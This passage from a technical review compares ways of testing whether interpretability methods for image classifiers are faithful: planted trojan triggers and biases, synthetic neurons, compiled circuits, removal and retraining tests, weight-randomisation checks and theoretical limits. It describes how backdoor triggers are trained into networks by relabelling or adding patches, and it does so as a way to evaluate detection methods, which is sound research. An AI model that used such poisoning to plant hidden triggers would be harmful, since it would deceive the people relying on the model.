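| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

For the natural-feature trojans, Casper and colleagues changed only labels, relabeling photographs that contained forks as "cicada". The network learns to associate forks with cicadas much as an ordinary ImageNet classifier learns to associate them with food. Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an "orangutan" but should have no effect on other objects. To train the network to ignore the star on other objects, they also added it to pictures of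 those objects without changing the labels.

They first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. Each method's score was the correlation between its attribution map and a mask of the patch. The control was an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only Occlusion consistently beat it. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest, including Integrated Gradients, were not.

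The scoring may be partly responsible. The patch covers 64 × 64 of the picture's 224 × 224 pixels. If the network recognises the smiley from one quarter of the patch, a map of exactly that quarter has a correlation of only 0.48 with the mask. Occlusion covers rectangular regions, so its maps may fit a square patch better for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Mass accuracy, the score from CLEVR-XAI, would give the maximum score to both a map of that quarter and a map of the whole patch. Still, there is reason to doubt a method that can't beat an edge detector on a trigger that works over 90% of the time.

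### Asking people to name the trigger

An engineer looking for an unknown fault usually has no images that show it, but feature synthesis methods don't need any. They start from a target class such as "bullfrog" and construct an image that makes the network output that class. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these methods. For each trojan, they generated 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Participants looked at the ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

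No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time. The best ones were of two kinds:

- Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator to make patches that fool the network in many different pictures and positions.
- SNAFUE starts with such patches, then searches about 265,000 real images for ones that produce similar activations and also fool the network.

TABOR, which was built to recover trojans, showed no convincing success. Images of what activates individual internal neurons were less useful than images made for the output class, even though Casper and colleagues picked the neurons that contributed most to that class. They suspect that several neurons together recognise a trigger, so looking at them one at a time mostly turns up distractions. No method revealed the style triggers. Showing people all nine sets of images worked slightly better than the best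 single method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The follow-up was a public contest, described by Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The score to beat was 49%, and an improved generator method called RFLA-Gen2 beat it. The contest also asked entrants to name four secret natural-feature triggers in the same network:

| Method | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
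|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Some of the wrong answers look sensible. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves go with punching bags, so the network may well have learned both associations from ordinary ImageNet pictures. If so, SNAFUE lost points for finding real associations, because the contest measures only whether a method recovers the planted one.

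The two methods that found all four triggers both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helped with this problem. TextCAVs is a variant of TCAV that uses CLIP to make a concept vector from a word instead of example pictures. It ranks words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than the clean one, which removes most of the ordinary associations. When a fault comes from ordinary training, nobody has a clean copy to compare with. A shared benchmark should therefore report results with and without access to a clean network.

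### Biases planted in the training data

Planting a bias is milder than planting a trojan, since every picture keeps its correct label. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) provides six sets of pictures selected to contain such biases, along with one model's attribution maps and hand-written concept labels for the regions they highlight. The sets cover ambulances and vans, male and female pedestrians, and three kinds of sea and freshwater animal.

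The study behind the release, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, planted biases in several ways. In one version of the pedestrian data, all the men face the camera and all the women face away. Other versions add text to the pictures, and the most interesting of these makes only a combination informative:

| | No city name | City name |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | Female | Male |
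| Date and time | Male | Female |

Neither the presence of a time nor the presence of a city predicts the class by itself, so a method that lists important concepts one by one can't describe this rule even if it finds both.

Balayn and colleagues used the data to test their own method, SECA. People name the objects and colours in the highlighted regions of each picture, and a statistical test finds which concepts, or pairs of concepts, are associated with each predicted class, scoring each association from 0 to 1. When yellow and white text marked the two classes, the top concept scored 0.96. In the version with cities, the top result was "no city and no minutes" at 0.5. This is close to the 0.58 that a perfect detector for one cell of the table above would score if the cells are equally common, with each covering about a quarter of the pictures.

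The evidence that the classifiers learned the planted rule is weak. Balayn and colleagues relied on training accuracy close to 100%, but a network can fit its training pictures without learning that rule. A direct test would be to swap the text between male and female pictures and check whether the predictions flip. Dembinsky and colleagues came closer to this in their newer shortcut experiments by assigning the shortcut at random in the test pictures.

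A classifier with a confirmed bias also uses other features. SECA's output for the version with cities also included "coat", with a score of 0.19. The classifier may have used coats a little, or the maps may have been too imprecise to separate coats from the text, which was often next to them. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully evaluate whether an explanation is complete without an exact ground truth.

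More recent work uses known biases in this way too. *ConceptScope* (2025), a method for finding biases in datasets, detects the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds and also reports unlabelled biases in ImageNet, such as objects that tend to appear together. But finding a bias in a dataset doesn't show that a particular model relies on it, so a benchmark of explanations would still need to test each model, for example by swapping backgrounds.

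### Units with a chosen concept

Testing a method that labels single units requires units whose correct labels are known. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) made artificial units of this kind to test MAIA, a system in which a vision-language model, originally GPT-4V, runs experiments on a unit. MAIA can find the images that activate the unit most, generate new images, edit them (for example, by adding antelope horns to a horse) and revise its hypothesis when the activations don't fit.

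Each synthetic neuron is an object detector that accepts text. The researcher gives it a concept, and it returns a mask of where the concept appears and an activation, which is the probability that the concept is present. It looks like any other unit to MAIA.

To score a description, Rott Shaham and colleagues measured how well it predicts activations:

1. For every description, from MAIA, MILAN or a human expert, a language model writes seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for neutral pictures.
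2. The prompts from all three sources go into one pool of 42.
3. For each description, another language model picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. An image generator draws them, and the unit's average activation on the two groups is the result.

MAIA's descriptions predicted high activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the human experts', for both real and synthetic neurons. The shared pool of prompts can expose incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one method's description mentions only trains, pictures from another method's dog prompts may end up among the first method's neutral pictures and produce high activations. But if all three descriptions omit dogs, the pool contains no dog prompts and the omission doesn't affect the scores. With synthetic neurons, a benchmark can fix this by adding prompts based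 on the true concept.

The chosen concept is also an imperfect ground truth. If the detector for "hat" also fires on helmets, a method that outputs "hats and helmets" has described the unit correctly, but its answer doesn't match the chosen concept. The detector's actual outputs on a labelled set of pictures would be a safer ground truth. Synthetic neurons also stand alone, so they can't be used to test whether a method identifies what a unit does for the rest of a network.

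A benchmark for agents like MAIA has to fix the underlying model and a budget. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, at a cost of about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. About 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units got no description on the first attempt and needed another run. A leaderboard that left out failed units would reward a system for failing on the hard ones.

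### Circuits known by construction

Researchers have built transformers with known circuits for processing sequences of tokens. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled transformer, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The circuit consists of exactly these parts, so researchers can score a circuit-finding method by how many true connections it finds and how many false ones it adds.

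Compiled weights are unusually tidy because each variable has its own place in the activations. InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gets more natural weights by training a network to follow a program. During training, it runs the network on one input but replaces one component's output with that component's output on a second input. The network has to give the answer the program would give if the matching variable had been swapped. If a component has no role in the program, swapping its output must leave the answer unchanged, which discourages the network from computing the answer through such components.

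A vision version could start with drawings of birds. Suppose the program reads the beak and the tail, then looks up the species. The designer assigns the beak to one attention head and the tail to another. Bird A has a hooked beak and a red tail, and bird B has a straight beak and a blue tail. If the network is given bird A but the beak head's output is replaced with its output for bird B, the network should output the species with a straight beak and a red tail.

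FunnyBirds as published couldn't supply that label for most pairs, because most combinations of parts don't belong to any species. The designer would need a rule that assigns a label to every combination. The two birds should also have the same pose and viewpoint, because otherwise the head's output from B describes a beak at patches where A has a wing or the sky.

Part of the mechanism would stay unknown, because no one can write down exactly how to recognise a beak from pixels. A program for text can start from the tokens, but an image network would have to learn to detect the beak, and the known circuit would begin only once the beak is represented as a variable.

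### Testing a circuit when no true circuit is known

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for circuits in ordinary vision transformers, where there is no answer key. Their method, Vi-CD, treats attention heads and processing blocks as nodes and the contributions they pass to later nodes as edges. It uses pairs of pictures, such as a photograph $x$ of a zebra and a copy $\tilde x$ in which an editor has removed the zebra and filled in the background. For a candidate circuit $C$, each node $v$ receives

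$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the contribution of an earlier node $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Edges in the circuit therefore carry information from the zebra picture, and all others carry information from the copy. Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time and drops each one whose removal barely changes the zebra score.

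The first test is sufficiency, meaning that the circuit alone preserves the model's behaviour, and the second is sparsity. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and random circuits did much worse.

The copy has the same background as the original picture, so edges that carry only background information make no difference and drop out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues want this because they are looking for the pathways for objects. But if a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, removing the bird would leave its output unchanged, and a circuit with no edges would pass the test. A benchmark should report the score of this empty circuit and include copies with a changed background.

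A more demanding test is to interfere with a circuit and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture changes the predicted class. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for these attacks and suppressed the attack's direction in them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Text around the border was harder to counter, and clean accuracy fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the circuits carry information about the written word, though not that they are the only ones that do.

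There may not be a single route. The circuits Vi-CD found for the same class from different samples of pictures had an intersection over union of 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 75 to 89 edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy in the model and suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits. An unstable method would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a network with a known circuit.

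### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat the variation as a fault to remove. They run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of a class's pictures and keep only the components that the method selects in almost all of them. In their main vision experiments, each subset omits each picture with probability $p = 0.6$, and a component has to be selected in more than 95% of the subsets ($\tau = 0.95$).

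The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone replaces one picture in the full set. In 60% of subsets that picture is absent anyway, so nothing changes. In the other 40% the component could drop out every time, which lowers its share from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, still a majority. With $r$ changes, the share can fall by at most $1 - p^r$, so the component keeps its majority as long as

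$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With these settings the bound is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed picture. Covering five changed pictures at the same threshold would require leaving out about 89% of the pictures each time, which is feasible only for large sets. The guarantee also ensures only that a component keeps a majority, so the component could still fall below the 0.95 threshold for inclusion.

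The circuits were smaller and more accurate than those of the original method. On a ResNet-101, here are the accuracies on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 78% | 7% |
| Original circuits | 83% | 60% |
| Certified circuits | 95% | 94% |

A circuit that is right 94% of the time does not faithfully reproduce a network that is right 7% of the time, though Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. They test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get 100% on crocodiles. Running every circuit on pictures of other classes would reveal this problem.

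The usual definition of a faithful circuit has the same gap. Żukowska and colleagues require that the full model's performance exceed the circuit's by no more than a small $\epsilon$, so a circuit that far outperforms the model passes. A benchmark should instead compare the circuit's and the model's outputs on each image, and count it as an error when the circuit is right and the model is wrong.

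Removing unstable components from a circuit can also remove components that the network uses. For the class "digital watch", the certified circuit dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call these cues spurious, and a good watch detector should ignore them. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation that omits them describes the network incorrectly.

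### Whether planted mechanisms are a fair test

The main objection to all of these designs is that planted mechanisms may be easier to find than learned ones, or otherwise different from them. Casper and colleagues accept much of this, because networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than real faults. The usual reply is that failing an easy test is still informative, and the report on the contest defends trojans as a "basic sanity check".

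This reply works well when the planted mechanism differs from a learned one only in strength. If a gradient map can't point to a smiley face that almost always determines the output, it is unlikely to do better with a subtle cue. The reply is weaker when the planted mechanism is of a different kind. A method designed to find objects might miss jaguar fur spread over a whole picture and still be good at finding the objects that ordinary networks rely on.

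Casper and colleagues also tested SNAFUE on faults that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had found nine cases where pasting one natural image into another fools an ImageNet classifier. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help, and most resembled the ones people had found. It also found new cases, such as black and white birds that make the classifier output "killer whale". In the contest, however, it named only one of the four secret triggers. The contest was harder, since only one object counted as correct for each trigger, while any patch that fooled the network counted in the other test. Still, rejecting SNAFUE because of its contest result would have meant losing a method that finds real faults.

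Passing a planted test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the planted trigger may be unusually strong. Casper and colleagues put each patch trigger into 1 in 3,000 training pictures. A benchmark could train more networks with rarer triggers and report the weakest one that each method still finds. It could also give methods credit for finding triggers that nobody planted, if a check confirms them. For example, if a method answers "barrel" when the planted trigger for "drum" is a carrot, the organisers can paste barrels into other pictures and see whether the network starts to output "drum".

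## Removing inputs and randomising weights

A planted trigger gives a known answer but requires training a network around it. Removal tests work on ordinary classifiers and need no concept labels. If a map gives the goldfinch's wing a high score, covering the wing should lower the landbird score more than covering the trees does. Researchers still evaluate new methods this way. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses perturbation tests alongside FunnyBirds to evaluate a method that combines attribution maps with concepts.

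### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes regions by replacing their pixels with a filler, such as grey, black or a heavy blur. It starts with the regions the map ranks as most important and records the class probability after each step. An insertion test starts with only filler and restores the regions in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the resulting probability curve (AUC). *Less is More* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a good map has a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC.

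Suppose the goldfinch photograph consists of four equal regions, and the classifier gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Regions still visible | Probability of "landbird" |
|---|---|
| Wing, head, trees, sky | 0.9 |
| Head, trees, sky | 0.5 |
| Trees, sky | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 |
| Wing | 0.6 |
| Wing, head | 0.8 |
| Wing, head, trees | 0.9 |

A map that ranks the regions wing, head, trees, sky has the deletion curve 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1. Averaging neighbouring values gives the area:

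$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \tfrac14\,(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325$$

Its insertion curve is 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, with an area of 0.70. A map with the reverse ranking gets the same two scores swapped, 0.70 for deletion and 0.325 for insertion. This always happens when both tests use the same filler, because inserting regions in one order gives the same curve, read backwards, as deleting them in the reverse order.

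The area under the curve also depends on the classifier's confidence. A network that gives the full photograph a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9 tends to have a lower deletion AUC even if its maps are no better. Deletion and insertion scores are therefore comparable only between maps of the same network.

### Why blank regions are a problem

A photograph with a grey square is unlike anything in the training data. If grey squares push the classifier towards "waterbird", covering the sky with one will lower the landbird score even though the sky was irrelevant.

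Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with them rather than from missing information.

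### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this experiment into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each modified training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test set. A larger drop counts as a better map.

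The controls are a random ranking and an edge detector. On ImageNet and two other photo collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad made the maps worse. Two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

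ROAR requires a lot of computation. The study trained five networks for each combination of 18 pixel-ranking methods and five levels of removal, a total of 450 training runs per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested only eight methods with three runs each, but still had to use CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, because ImageNet would have taken too long.

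A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They support ROAR with an artificial dataset of 16 features, in which each example has the form

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

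The label is whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are noise, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero. The other twelve features therefore contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed these twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all twelve were gone. They conclude that retraining correctly shows that the ranking is bad.

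In the formula, however, all 16 features contain the same noise $\eta$, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The best-fitting model does give those twelve non-zero weights, so removing them damages the model, and the test without retraining correctly registers a loss. ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels held beyond what the rest contain, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them.

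### Outlines, blocks and better filler

Retraining also lets the network use the shape of the removed region as a clue. If a map traces a goldfinch exactly and the test paints those pixels grey, the grey region is shaped like a goldfinch. The retrained network can learn to recognise that shape, so its accuracy stays high and the precise map gets a bad score.

ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the edge of the removed region is hard to detect. This also makes retraining unnecessary, which eliminates most of the computation. The filled region is still a smear that no camera would produce, and users have to trust that the network treats it as uninformative.

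Better filler doesn't solve another problem, which Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found. They compared two controls that contain no information about any network. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB:

| Share of picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
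|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is by far the better explanation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so scattered gaps destroy little information, while a large gap can hide the whole bird. A method that produces smooth maps therefore has an advantage over one that produces speckled maps, whether or not it is more faithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that this might happen, after finding that smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR performance to the level of Grad-CAM's.

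Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of various methods and controls on three datasets. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. A blur uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. They conclude that a better score alone is not evidence of a more informative map.

That conclusion is right, but the blurring result is weaker evidence for it than the random rectangle result. Averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate without adding information, and blurring a speckled gradient map may do the same, so some of the improvement could be real. This can't explain the random rectangle result. A benchmark that uses removal should include random rectangles as a control, and a method that marks compact regions should have to beat random regions that are equally compact.

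### Networks that tolerate a missing patch

FunnyBirds avoided unfamiliar inputs by training its networks on birds with missing parts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) did something similar for ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 patches and fine-tuned a network for 30 epochs on these photographs, with one random patch blanked out in half of them. Their test removes one patch at a time, so the network has already trained on the kinds of pictures used in the test.

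For each photograph, they rank the 16 patches by the drop in the class score and rank them again by the total attribution in each patch. The result is the average correlation $r$ between the two rankings:

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m}\big\rangle_{m},\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{-m})\big\rangle_{m}\Big)$$

Here $A_{n,m}$ is the attribution in patch $m$ of photograph $n$, $x_n^{-m}$ is the photograph without that patch, and IDSDS stands for "in-domain single-deletion score". A random attribution map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The missing patch can't reveal the class, because its position is random. One fine-tuned network can also evaluate every method, and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about seven hours.

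The table shows how the repair changes results on that network. Only the last two columns use the same scale.

| Method | Deleting patches one after another | Single patch, original network | Single patch, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from noise | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a blank image | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
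| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning hardly changes the scores of the two plain versions of Integrated Gradients, but Grad-CAM's score falls by nearly a third and it drops from first place. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage in ordinary deletion tests therefore seems to come from the network's reaction to blank patches. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two top-scoring methods in ROAR, ranks last of these five.

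The ranking of methods stayed almost the same after changing the filler from a blank to noise or blur (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96) and after retraining with other random seeds. A finer grid of 64 patches also kept the order roughly the same, but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to distinguish.

Fine-tuning slightly changes the network that the test examines. Hesse and colleagues found that the class probabilities of the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG16. This comparison is lenient because two different architectures are bound to differ more. A stricter control would fine-tune a second copy for 30 epochs without blank patches and check whether its class probabilities change as much.

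The score uses only rankings, so it doesn't depend on a network's confidence, and Hesse and colleagues use it to compare networks. They found that maps scored lower on deeper ResNets and lowest on a vision transformer, and they conclude that these networks are harder to explain correctly. But these networks also lose less accuracy when a patch is removed. Removing the most damaging patch lowers accuracy by 27 points for a fine-tuned ResNet-18, 21 for a ResNet-152 and 18 for the transformer. If most patches barely matter, they are nearly tied, and no map can predict their true ranking well. Publishing the size of the drops next to each score would show how often this happens.

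BagNet had the highest score, 0.80, and also ranked first in FunnyBirds. Like the FunnyBirds correctness score, this measure understates the importance of regions that can substitute for one another.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A faithful saliency map should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the first, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers, and trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them.

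Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer of the backward pass, failed because its maps looked the same for a trained network and a random one. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. Yet guided backpropagation agreed best with human marks on the gender photographs in Saliency-Bench, so a benchmark based on human marks alone could reward a map that barely depends on the network.

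For Integrated Gradients, the verdict depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of the bird stayed visible after many layers were random, and so did the correlation between the sizes of the attributions. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. The reason is that Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient. A three-pixel example shows the effect:

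| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Product, trained | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| Product, random | −10 | 2 | 0 |

Both maps rank the pixels 1, 2, 3 by size, so their rank correlation is 1. When signs are included, the rankings are opposite and the correlation is −1. The sizes depend mostly on the pixel values, so a heatmap without signs shows mainly the input image, and the change in the network shows up only in the signs.

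Later work found more choices that affect the outcome:

- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on how the new weights are drawn. The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was random.
- *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on a transformer and found more similarity with ordinary (Pearson) correlation than with rank correlation.
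- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task itself matters. It used pictures that combine two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had to name, and the maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

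The two-object result is a good reason to doubt that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. In a photograph of one bird on a plain background, most of the edges belong to the bird, so a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of the bird. With two objects in the image, the two networks' maps can differ visibly. The original failure still matters to anyone who uses the method on ordinary photographs, where you can't tell a trained network from a random one by its maps.

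Neither side's evidence shows that the weight-randomisation check measures faithfulness. A method that outputs new random noise each time would pass perfectly, because its maps before and after randomisation are uncorrelated. A benchmark can still use the check to flag methods whose maps barely change when the weights are randomised, provided it fixes the images, the randomisation procedure and the similarity measure, and reports results with and without the signs of the attribution values.

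### A limit on complete and linear methods

Some methods come with mathematical guarantees instead of test results. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, which means that the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output on the picture $x$ and on a baseline $x'$, such as a black image:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

SHAP uses the average output over many baseline images. Both methods are also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

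*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties don't guarantee that an attribution shows how the output changes when one feature changes a little. The core of the argument needs only one feature, say the brightness of the wing, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Model A's landbird score rises steadily from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the photograph, and keeps rising if the wing gets brighter still. Model B's score also starts at 0, but it climbs to 2 at half the photograph's brightness, falls to 1 in the photograph and keeps falling. Completeness forces both attributions to be $1 - 0 = 1$, yet making the wing in the photograph slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's. Linearity extends the example to many features, because other features' functions can be added without changing this attribution.

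For the theorem, a user has two candidate descriptions of how the output changes near $x$, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description, for whichever model makes that hardest. Sensitivity is the same for the second description. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

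and a coin toss already achieves ½ + ½. The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around its value in $x$, with at least part of the baseline outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to contain ones that follow either description near $x$ and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

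This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on photographs might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. For random curves of the form $ax^n - x$, evaluated at $x = 1$ with a suitable baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing.

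The experiments on images are the least informative part. Each feature was a single pixel, varied by up to 10% of its range, and plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than SHAP. One pixel hardly affects a classifier, and users of heatmaps care about regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often the methods fail for a whole region, such as a wing.

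The theorem leaves several options open. Plain gradients are not complete, but they correctly identify the effect of a sufficiently small change. Complete and linear methods work for linear models, and could work for networks if someone showed that training rules out models like B. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) adds that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so the axioms help little in choosing between them.

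Bilodeau and colleagues mainly advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. In the single-patch removal test, following this advice reproduces the answer key, which consists of 17 runs per photograph: one with the full picture and one for each of the 16 patches with that patch removed. A method that makes those 17 runs scores 1, so a heatmap is worth having only if it takes less computation or also answers other questions. A benchmark should therefore report how many times each method runs the network, as *Less is More* does.

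### Rebuilding the output from concepts

Removal is even harder to define for concepts. Setting a "yellow" direction to zero in a network's activations may leave some information about yellow, affect other concepts, or produce activations that no photograph would cause. ConEx has a similar difficulty. Elisha and colleagues avoid filling masked areas with zeros when they build concept vectors, because the edges of the masks would contaminate the vectors, but they still blank out regions to measure how much a concept matters.

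*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) avoids removal. It studies methods that find concepts without labels and give each concept an importance for each class. If such an explanation is faithful, its concept scores and importances should be enough to recalculate the network's output. Recalculating it requires a surrogate, a rule for turning the explanation back into class scores.

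The choice of surrogate can hide errors. Two earlier methods, ConceptSHAP and ICE, use different surrogates. ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network with about a million parameters, which may recover the right answer from the concept scores even if a person reading them could not. ICE uses the concept scores to rebuild the activations of the network being explained, then runs that network's last layer on them. Neither surrogate uses the importances, although the explanation shown to users includes them.

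Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF, allows only a weighted sum. If $c_{ik}$ is the score of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, the rebuilt class score is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}$$

This has the same form as the last layer of most classifiers, and it has nothing to train. SURF compares the rebuilt scores with the real ones directly and also after converting both to probabilities:

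$$\text{error} = \frac12 \sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the maximum. Suppose the real probabilities are 0.6 for landbird, 0.3 for waterbird and 0.1 for bat, and the rebuilt ones are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top class is right, but the error is 0.2 because the explanation swaps the probabilities of waterbird and bat.

To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the last layer itself. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The table gives the probability error on a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of object:

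| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
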